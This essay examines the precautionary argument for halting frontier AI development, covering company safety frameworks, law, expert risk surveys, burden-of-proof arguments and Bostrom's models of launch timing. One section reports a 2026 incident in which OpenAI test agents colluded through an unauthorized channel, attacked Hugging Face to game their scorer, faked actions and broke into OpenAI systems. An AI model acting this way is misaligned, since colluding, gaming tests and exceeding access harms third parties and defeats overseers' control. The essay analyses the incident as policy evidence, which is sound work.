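AI companies have also made their own promises. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. Unlike the 2023 letter, the policy allowed work to continue until a model came close to a specified danger.

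Other companies published similar frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing, and it was unclear who would make the final decision. None scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would tolerate, so outsiders could hardly tell when a company had reached its limit. The scores measure what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do.

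The promises have since weakened. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that in July an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it is not neutral, but Anthropic's change of policy is publicly documented.

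Companies have nevertheless paused some work after safety incidents, but they decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents escaped, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Anthropic paused some training after attacks by rogue agents, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

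### What existing law requires

No AI law in the European Union, California or New York orders a halt. The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such frameworks and covers models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on such frameworks.

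California can fine a developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. The fine could in principle make a promise to pause enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep the promise vague. And $1 million is trivial for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

### Which proposals are precautionary?

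All the proposals concern possible catastrophes, so the main difference in their triggers is the evidence they require:

| Proposal | Evidence in the trigger | Burden of proof | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Plausible threat | On developers | Pause of at least six months |
| 2025 statement | Plausible threat | On developers, who also need public support | Moratorium on superintelligence |
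| Draft treaty | Plausible threat | On developers | Moratorium on large training runs and some research |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Plausible threat | Irrelevant for superintelligence; on developers of other advanced AI | Permanent ban and a temporary halt |
| Amodei's pacing | Recent incidents and faster progress | Shared between companies, evaluators and government | Waiting periods and a power to block models |
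| AI Futures pause, shares or lag | Plausible threat | None, since the limits apply to safe and unsafe models alike | Pause or slowdown |
| AI Futures risk cap | Estimated risk above the cap | On outside assessors | Limits on risky development |
| Company frameworks | Signs of dangerous capabilities | Company judges itself | Safeguards, possibly a pause |

The first four are precautionary in form, because they would stop work before anyone had shown that a particular system was dangerous. So are the AI Futures Project's pause, minimum shares and lag. Their supporters have some evidence. Scher and colleagues, for example, cite current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks. But this evidence concerns systems that people can still control, and inferring a risk of extinction from it requires a further argument.

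Company frameworks are closer to ordinary product regulation. Development goes ahead until tests reveal a danger, which is a weakness if models can recognize the tests. Amodei's proposal lies in between. He starts from events that have already happened, but he worries most about what more capable agents with similar faults might do.

The 2025 statement and the draft treaty could meet the European Commission's requirement that precautions be provisional, since both allow superintelligence once it is safe. The permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill could not meet it, because lifting the ban would take a new act of Congress, whatever scientists found.

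The 2025 statement would bar everyone from building superintelligence for as long as the evidence stays inconclusive. Amodei, by contrast, writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, so it would carry on as long as it was unconvinced.

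## The precautionary argument for halting AI research

The precautionary argument is strongest when it targets superintelligence and the frontier systems that lead towards it, rather than all AI research. It has five premises:

1. There is credible evidence that such systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophe would be irreversible and could include human extinction.
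3. Nobody can now show that the systems would be safe, and proof of danger may come too late.
4. The cost of a halt, including the benefits people would give up, is acceptable.
5. A halt would work, and would not bring about a comparable catastrophe.

If all five premises are true, governments should stop the development of these systems until somebody can show that they are safe. The first three premises make up the trigger. The other two concern the remedy, and someone can accept the trigger but reject a halt as too costly or unworkable. For example, Klotz (2026) argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* for a duty of caution towards AI with general intelligence but does not want people to abandon AI research. The premises about cost and effectiveness still need testing, but they matter only if the trigger holds.

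### What AI researchers think

The largest survey of AI researchers drew 2,778 responses in 2023. Of these respondents, 1,321 estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some respondents gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

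Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people who already feared an existential catastrophe. Only about 14% of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited responded. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that it asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four different ways and got similar answers, with a median of 5% for most versions and 10% for one. This partly answers the complaint about wording, but it does not show that the respondents were typical.

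Survey results can depend heavily on who responds. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of a similar outcome at 40–60%. Individual experts also disagree widely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 70%, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety ideas, which partly explained their disagreement about existential risk. Familiarity with AI safety does not show who is right, however. Understanding the arguments may make people worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to study the subject.

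Newer surveys provide only indirect evidence. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged each of the 24 AI risks they considered more than 5% likely to cause a catastrophe. But their definition of a catastrophe included losses of more than $100 billion (IDM, *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*), so a severe cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The experts also disagreed about which risks mattered most. Only 21.6% placed dangerous AI capabilities among their top three concerns for the next five years, compared with 26.8% for weapons and cyberattacks (Noetel, 2026).

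*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most experts expected far less than the imminent superintelligence that AI company leaders had warned about. These forecasts may already be out of date, because the panel made them in 2025, before leading models could finish tasks that take a person a working week.

Some warnings have become more urgent. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. Official assessments are more cautious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) found that experts disagreed about how likely a loss of control was, but broadly agreed that the systems of the time could not cause one. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety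 Report, by Bengio and colleagues, still treated the likelihood as unknown.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 is the most important evidence from outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing whether agents could exploit known software weaknesses, and each agent was supposed to work alone. Some accidentally received impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat.

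METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, describes what followed. About 1,200 agents found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked so that they could trick it.

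The agents' recorded reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some took part in experiments even though doing so risked making them fail their own tasks. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained faked actions, all small-scale. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people.

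Bengio and colleagues give three conditions for a complete loss of control: the ability to undermine oversight, a tendency to do so, and enough access to cause serious damage. All three were present in the incident in a modest form. The agents also did things as a group that single agents of similar ability probably could not, so testing agents one at a time may miss part of the danger.

But the agents were trying to get a good test score, and METR did not report any attempt to seize power. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and the later part of the incident, in which agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The incident is strong evidence that advanced agents can work together against the restrictions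 people put on them, but much weaker evidence that more capable agents could cause extinction.

### The sceptics' best case

Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sorts objections to AI risk arguments into six groups, ranging from the claim that superintelligence is impossible to the claim that people could switch it off. He criticises this scepticism and compares it to climate change denial, so his list is a poor guide to how strong the objections are.

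One of the better ones comes from Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine. He argues that every doomsday scenario depends on "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that the disaster does not happen if any of them fails. This is a good reason to distrust a vivid story. But if a scenario has five steps and each has an even chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of disaster is

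0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03,

or 3%, which is still high for human extinction. There may also be several routes to the same disaster, and an argument against one of them leaves the rest. Yampolskiy points out, for example, that somebody might build a dangerous system on purpose.

Another objection is that nobody can estimate the risk. *AI Snake Oil*, a newsletter written by computer scientists, argues that extinction caused by AI is so unlike any earlier event that history provides no basis for estimating its probability. It adds that a government should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

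The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees, arguing in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that forecasters can divide the scenario into parts that do have precedents. AI already outperforms people in some fields. Existing systems sometimes pursue the wrong goal; one that was supposed to sort data quickly deleted it all. More capable species, including humans, have driven others extinct. Forecasters can estimate a probability for each part and multiply the probabilities.

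Tokson's method works, but its answer is hardly more precise than a guess. Suppose we put the chance of superintelligence at 50–90%, the chance that it is then dangerously misaligned at 10–60%, and the chance that this leads to extinction at 1–50%. These ranges are invented, but not absurdly wide. Multiplying the low figures gives 0.05%, and the high ones 27%. The sceptics are therefore right that policymakers should not treat any one number as a measurement.

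The principle about freedom goes too far. Tokson objects that it would invalidate a vast number of existing laws. It would also have protected asbestos manufacturers for as long as a reasonable person could doubt the evidence. The principle still gives some reason to oppose a halt, which would restrict people far more than a duty to test and report would.

The weakest part of the case for danger is the step from misbehaviour to extinction. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* acknowledged that researchers had described the paths from a loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". The Hugging Face incident makes the first part of such a path easier to believe, but adds little evidence that it would end in catastrophe. Sceptics can reasonably say that the incident was an engineering failure and that companies will learn from it, as they have from others.

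### How unlikely must a disaster be before people can ignore it?

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He thinks many sceptics judge the risk by the wrong standard. He wrote the essay partly in response to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price replied that the journal lacked the expertise to dismiss the concerns of leading AI researchers, let alone with the certainty that such a large threat requires.

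Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had argued against the launch because seals in the booster rockets could fail in cold weather, but managers overruled them. NASA's management was aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers thought the real risk was closer to 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests a very rough comparison with commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. He would treat that rate as an upper limit on acceptable risk.

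The rule is sensible, but it has no natural stopping point. NASA's target allowed an expected loss of 7 / 100,000 = 0.00007 lives per launch. To keep the expected loss that low with eight billion lives at stake, the chance of extinction would have to be below

0.00007 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000000000000009,

or about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody could ever show that a risk was that small, and people would have to investigate every imaginable threat to humanity. This is Munthe's black hole problem in another form.

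A low bar for probability therefore needs a separate requirement for evidence. Improbable threats are easily confused with threats that lack evidence. Astronomers have excellent evidence that a large asteroid could hit the Earth, although it is very unlikely in any given century. There is no evidence for an undetectable demon, however destructive the demon is said to be. Price's rule forbids dismissing a threat merely because it is improbable, but it does not require people to believe in a threat without evidence.

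The evidence needed also depends on the proposed response. Funding research or outside evaluations requires very little evidence, but a halt requires more because it would place a heavy burden on everyone. A reasonable minimum seems to be a mechanism that fits what people know about AI, real examples of its early steps, and serious concern among qualified experts. Loss of control over future AI now meets that standard. Extinction meets it less clearly, because no real example shows how the later steps would happen.

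### Extinction and loss of control

People who lose control of an AI system will not necessarily die. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* distinguishes keeping control of an AI system from aligning it with human goals, and the worst outcome requires failing at both. People can correct a misaligned system if they still control it, and an aligned system may still act in their interests after they lose control, although they would depend on it completely.

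Even then the damage may be limited. The *International AI Safety Report* compares uncontrolled AI to computer viruses, which have spread almost irreversibly for decades without destroying the internet. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a superintelligent system could adapt and plan in ways that a virus cannot. But it shows that an irreversible event need not be catastrophic, since copies of an AI system might circulate forever and be only an expensive nuisance.

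Permanent loss of control could also be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone, if people could never again decide their own future. This is why the question in the 2023 survey combined disempowerment with extinction. The median answer of 5% is an estimate of the chance of either outcome, not of extinction alone.

Kasirzadeh also distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system would overpower humanity abruptly. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Bostrom's argument that humanity might quickly become extinct because such a system could use the resources humans consist of and depend on. It also quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and others on "gradual disempowerment", in which many parts of society each drift away from human influence. This resembles an accumulative risk. Companies and then governments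 might hand decisions to AI until people no longer had the skills or the power to take them back.

The premise about irreversible harm is easiest to defend for a decisive catastrophe, because there would be no time to correct the mistake. In a gradual catastrophe, people could reverse nearly every step, at least early on, but they might not notice when reversal had become impossible.

The argument for a halt applies mainly to decisive risk, where the danger comes from a system more capable than any that exists, because not building that system removes the danger. A halt may do less about gradual disempowerment, where the danger comes from dependence on AI throughout society. That dependence could keep growing while research stood still, because businesses and governments would continue to adopt the models they already have. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a better reason to limit how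 people use AI than to halt research.

### Waiting for proof of danger

During climate negotiations in 1991, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the same reasoning to AI.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a company can be slow to find proof even when the evidence is on its own computers. An OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). In July, at least a week passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.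 There was far too much material for people to read, so METR's investigators later had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

In this case, the delay allowed data theft and some weeks of embarrassment. If the agents were more capable and had more ambitious goals, a week's delay might be enough to make the damage permanent. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe would happen that fast. A slower one might give plenty of warning, but that would help only if people recognized the warning and were willing to act.

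### Who should have to prove what?

Under most product law, critics would have to show that a new AI system was dangerous. There are two good reasons to put the burden of proof on developers instead.

Developers have most of the evidence about whether their systems are dangerous. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that after the July incident OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the same day as METR's. But Platformer points out that the company was not legally required to disclose so much. If outsiders have to prove danger, a developer can win by withholding what it knows. In 1995, Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, made a similar argument about French nuclear tests. He thought it logical to reverse the burden of proof when the party that may cause irreversible damage also holds the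 information about it.

The other reason is that wrongly trusting a superintelligent system could be much worse than wrongly distrusting it. Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room treats many people with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because missing a heart attack is much worse than running an unnecessary test. A criminal court puts the burden of proof on the prosecution because it considers convicting an innocent person worse than acquitting a guilty one. If misplaced trust in a superintelligent system could end humanity, its developer should have to make the case for trusting it.

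This reasoning assumes that stopping a safe system is a much less serious mistake than allowing a dangerous one. If a halt led to millions of deaths or caused a catastrophe of its own, critics of AI would also have to bear part of the burden of proof. The case for shifting that burden therefore depends partly on the premises about a halt's downsides and effectiveness.

### What would count as proof of safety?

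A complete loss of control requires ability, tendency and access all at once, so a developer could in principle show that a system is safe by ruling out any one of them.

The simplest way for a developer to show that a system is safe is to show that it is too weak to undermine human oversight. This has worked for many earlier models, but it becomes harder as capabilities grow, and by definition it cannot work for superintelligence. A developer could instead show that the system would never want to undermine oversight, but no reliable method for this exists. OpenAI's agents recognized that their attack was wrong and still took part, so showing that a model understands the rules does not show that it will follow them.

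The remaining way is to show that people could contain the system whatever its goals, which is how biologists justified resuming recombinant DNA research in 1975. *The Singapore Consensus* recommends trying to measure how likely each of the most promising methods of controlling AI is to succeed. In July 2026, OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart, a much easier problem than containing a superintelligence.

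Developers might also point to a long record without accidents. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, one can be 95% confident that the chance of failure is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 10 million, Price's figure for aviation, a developer would need

3 / 0.0000001 = 30 million

trials without a single failure. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so they complete that many in ten months. People use AI systems far more often than that, but ordinary uses are the wrong kind of trial. They say little about how a system would behave if it had a real opportunity to escape control, and it may behave differently if it recognizes a test. Nor can anyone include an existential catastrophe among the results and carry on counting.

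These difficulties lead to the objection that developers can never meet the demand. If the demand is for certainty, the objection is correct, and a "temporary" halt would be a permanent ban. But medicines regulators accept good evidence without requiring certainty, and a comparable standard for AI might require several independent safeguards, tests by outsiders who are trying to defeat them, and a low estimated risk even if one safeguard fails. That standard would be very hard to meet, but a developer could eventually do so.

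A version of the objection that is harder to answer is that a halt could prevent the research needed to lift it. Developers cannot fully test the safety of a system they are not allowed to build, and Amodei argues that weaker models taught researchers little about the dangers of stronger ones. Superintelligence cannot first be tested on a small group of volunteers, as a drug can. A halt could allow safety research on existing models and perhaps on slightly stronger ones, but somebody would have to decide how strong, and models within that limit might themselves be dangerous.

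The premise about proof is nevertheless well supported. Nobody can show today that superintelligence would be safe, even by a standard well short of certainty. It is less certain that proof of danger would come too late, but this is plausible enough for a precautionary argument.

### Does maximin support a halt?

Tokson uses these considerations to defend precautionary regulation through maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome. He argues that maximin is reasonable when a new technology brings a significant risk of catastrophe and nobody can measure the costs and benefits. He concludes that "meaningful regulation" is better than waiting, and he supported California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set basic safety requirements for frontier developers but was vetoed by the governor.

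Maximin does not easily lead to moderate regulation. If frontier development could cause extinction even with basic safety rules, the worst outcome is unchanged, and under maximin it doesn't matter that the rules make that outcome less likely. Strictly applied, maximin would favour a halt if a halt ruled out extinction. If extinction remained possible even after a halt, maximin could not rank the options. Tokson's preference for moderate rules makes more sense as a judgment about probabilities and costs, and he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits of AI probably outweigh the harms.

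Gardiner's four conditions for using maximin give a better test. One is that nobody can reliably say how likely the outcomes are. AI comes close to meeting this condition, since expert estimates run from below 0.01% to 70%. But Tokson also relies on the claim that a majority of experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or its equivalent. The survey supports this claim only for the question wording with the highest result, 51.4%. And if policymakers trust the 10% figure, they can calculate expected values and do not need maximin. The argument can use both the survey and maximin only if it treats the survey as evidence that the threat is credible, not as a measure of how likely it is.

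Gardiner also requires the feared outcomes to be realistic. Loss of control meets this condition, and extinction probably does too, though the evidence for it is weaker. The rejected option must also have a possible outcome that is unacceptable, as extinction plainly is. Finally, the option that maximin selects must guarantee an acceptable outcome. A halt does this only if it works and does not create a comparable danger.

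The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains they give up. Superintelligence might cure diseases that will otherwise kill some of the people making the choice, so for them life without it is not an acceptable minimum.

Supporters of a halt reply that people would keep the AI systems they already have, which can still bring large benefits, and that most of the further gains would only be postponed if the halt ends once developers can show safety. These points make the sacrifice smaller but not negligible, especially if the halt lasts for decades. Maximin alone therefore cannot justify a halt. The argument also has to compare what people would lose by waiting with the danger they would avoid.

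### Does international law already require action?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Bryan Druzin, Anatole Boute and Michael Ramsden argue that governments already have a legal duty to act. They combine the precautionary principle with the right to life, which nearly all countries recognize. This right forbids governments to kill people arbitrarily and also requires them to protect people from threats by others, including private companies.

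A threat to life need not be certain or immediate for governments to have a duty to address it. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty, said that governments must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, and it endorsed a precautionary approach to environmental dangers. In a 2022 case against Australia, the Committee considered threats from rising seas 10 to 15 years ahead. The European Court of Human Rights has applied a similar duty to dangerous activities, such as a waste site near people's homes. The precautionary argument is that these duties also require governments to address a credible threat of extinction from AI, including one that arises in their territory and endangers people elsewhere.

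This is a reasonable extension of existing law, but no court has adopted it. Lawyers still disagree about whether the precautionary principle binds countries in general and whether it applies outside environmental and health policy. In 2010 the International Court of Justice said that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof in the dispute before it. Human rights law does not directly bind AI companies, so the argument depends on governments regulating them.

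Even if a court accepted the argument, the resulting duty might not require a government to halt AI research. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden do not specify what form regulation should take. The European Court has required governments to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of other dangerous activities, and a government could do all of that for AI while allowing frontier development to continue.

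## The cost of delay

A halt would postpone whatever good superintelligence might do, including what Sunstein calls its "miracles". Some people who would have benefited would die in the meantime. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose lives count and how much safer the delay would make the technology.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) offers one of the most detailed arguments against a long delay. It compares building superintelligence to heart surgery, whereas opponents often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with advanced coronary disease may have only months to live without an operation. Surgery could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that people alive today are in a similar position, because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 of them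 every day. A superintelligent system that pursued human goals might cure all diseases and reverse ageing.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived. That gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

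(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%.

The limit is this high because 1,400 is much larger than 40. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead, the limit would fall to 1 − 40/60, or one third. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be two thirds. Even one third is far above the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, so modest medical gains would justify a launch on this measure. But most supporters of a halt want to delay superintelligence until it is safer, rather than give it up for ever.

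### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall while people wait. Suppose that a launch today would have a probability *p*₀ of killing everyone, and that safety research lowers this probability at a steady rate *r*. Meanwhile people die of other causes at a yearly rate *m*₀ = 1/40, which would drop to *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful launch. Life expectancy is then highest if the launch takes place after

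*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if the result is negative. Roughly speaking, it pays to wait as long as another year lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the chance of dying of something else in that year. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
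| 5% | None | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 90% a year, it reaches about 1% after 1.7 years, and there is little to gain from waiting longer. If it falls by only 1% a year, ten years of waiting would bring it down to 45%, while more than a fifth of the people in the model would die before the launch. The best wait is longest at intermediate rates of progress, when research takes years to reduce the risk but reduces it enough to justify the delay. If the risk is close to 100% and research achieves almost nothing, the best choice is never to launch.

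The model exaggerates the harm done by a short delay, because it gives everybody the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. Among eight billion people, that would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to about 62 million a year, because most people are fairly young. With the lower death rate in the formula, the best wait for a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year becomes about 11 years instead of eight months. It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they age. For a risk of 5% that falls equally fast, it is still best to launch at once.

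The length of the wait also depends heavily on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch. If a launch raised life expectancy only to 60 years, Bostrom's original formula would give a wait of 11 years instead of eight months for the same 20% risk.

Bostrom's optimal wait is longer when the calculation allows for people's aversion to risk, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them. Giving distant years less weight than near ones also lengthens the wait, unless life after the launch would be so much better that this weighting favours launching sooner. An effective treatment for ageing that did not need superintelligence would make waiting much less harmful. Bostrom calculates that if it cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now.

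### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Until somebody can build a system powerful enough to matter, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once the system exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very rapid progress for some weeks or months after that, fairly fast progress for about a year, and then diminishing returns. The best time for a pause is therefore after developers have the system and before they deploy it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his models, a pause of a few months or a few years is usually enough, and in some of them it even helps to hurry through the earlier stage.

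In another version of the model, the length of the pause depends on tests. Developers do not know how dangerous the system is, but they test it repeatedly as they make it safer. They launch soon if it keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. These crude tests can distinguish a terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but they cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

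Most advocates of a halt propose stopping before anyone has a superintelligent system, whereas a late pause would begin after one is built. A late pause answers the objection that a halt would leave researchers with nothing useful to study, but it assumes that developers can keep the finished system under control while they study it. In Bostrom's models, the danger from the system itself comes at launch. OpenAI's agents, however, broke out during a test, before anyone had decided to release anything. If a superintelligent system could do the same, people might never get the chance to delay its launch.

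### Whose lives, and whose decision?

The best launch date differs from person to person. Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with a life expectancy of 10 years should want to wait about four months, and someone with 60 years should want to wait almost 13 years. The sick and the poor also lose less if the launch goes badly and gain more if it goes well. Bostrom concludes that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier still.

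One could object that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, so the young should come first. Bostrom answers that extra years look unattractive in old age mainly because of illness, loneliness and failing abilities, which superintelligence might remedy. That is a fair reply if the remedy works, but the remedy does not help a 20-year-old who would have lived to 80 and dies in a failed launch.

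Average life expectancy also doesn't show how the risk is distributed across a society. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe in his models can also represent the expected share of the population that dies. If a launch were certain to kill 90% of people and give the rest 1,400 years, the average would be 140 years. That is well above 40, so the launch would pass his simplest test, even though hardly anyone would think it acceptable.

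The surgery analogy is weakest on consent. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would be making that choice for everyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström complains that Bostrom does not mention consent. He admits that requiring everyone's consent may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

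Häggström also argues that people want more than long and pleasant lives, since many care what happens to humanity after they die. He expects that most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, and the terminally ill might answer differently. But anyone who wants to make this choice for other people ought to find out what they would say.

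Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. But this argument covers only people who are already alive. The wish for humanity to continue has no similar opposing wish to offset it.

Bostrom states most of these limits himself. He considers only the interests of existing people and leaves future generations for later work. He also writes that nobody fully controls the timing, that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, and that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which an author makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The charge is partly fair, since the paper also calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it is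 appropriate only if future generations do not count. Still, it is legitimate to work out what follows from one moral view, and many people care far more about the living than about their distant descendants.

### Counting future generations

Philosophers call a view "person-affecting" if it considers only how an action affects people who exist or will exist anyway. On an "impersonal" view, it also matters how many people will live in the future and how well. Bostrom's best-known argument for patience, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), takes the impersonal view. Bostrom estimates that people could eventually settle so many stars that every second of delay in doing so loses the chance of more than ten trillion lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay would use up only a tiny fraction of the time available, whereas extinction would lose all of it. One percent of a billion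 years is 10 million years, so Bostrom concludes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

Häggström finds the 2026 paper out of character for Bostrom, but it develops a point Bostrom made in 2003. He wrote that people who care only about the living would have to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age, and should emphasize speed more.

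Even on the impersonal view, delay is risky, because something else could destroy humanity in the meantime. Suppose that other existential risks amount to 0.1% a year (an invented figure) and that superintelligence would end them if it went well. Suppose also that the risk of superintelligence itself destroying humanity is 5% today and falls by 10% a year. To give humanity the best chance of survival, people should wait 16 years, until the risk from AI falls to about 0.9%. Under the same assumptions, launching immediately is optimal in Bostrom's model for existing people.

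At today's rate, about a billion people would die in those 16 years. Nobody knows how many of them superintelligence would have saved, but the impersonal view requires the living to accept this sacrifice. Someone who rejects that view entirely can support a long halt only if the risk is high. Most people's views are probably somewhere in between, and the astronomical numbers do not determine how much weight they should give each side.

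### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

Besides lengthening lives, AI could make people much richer, and economists have asked how much risk people should accept in return. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Judging by what people in the United States pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life there is worth about $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from running the AI for another year is then 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so people should keep running it. If the annual risk were 2%, the loss would be 12% and they should stop immediately.

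As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and an extra year of life matters more. If running the AI carries a 1% existential risk each year, they should stop running it when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption. The timing depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a number called γ. If γ is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a total risk of one in three. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

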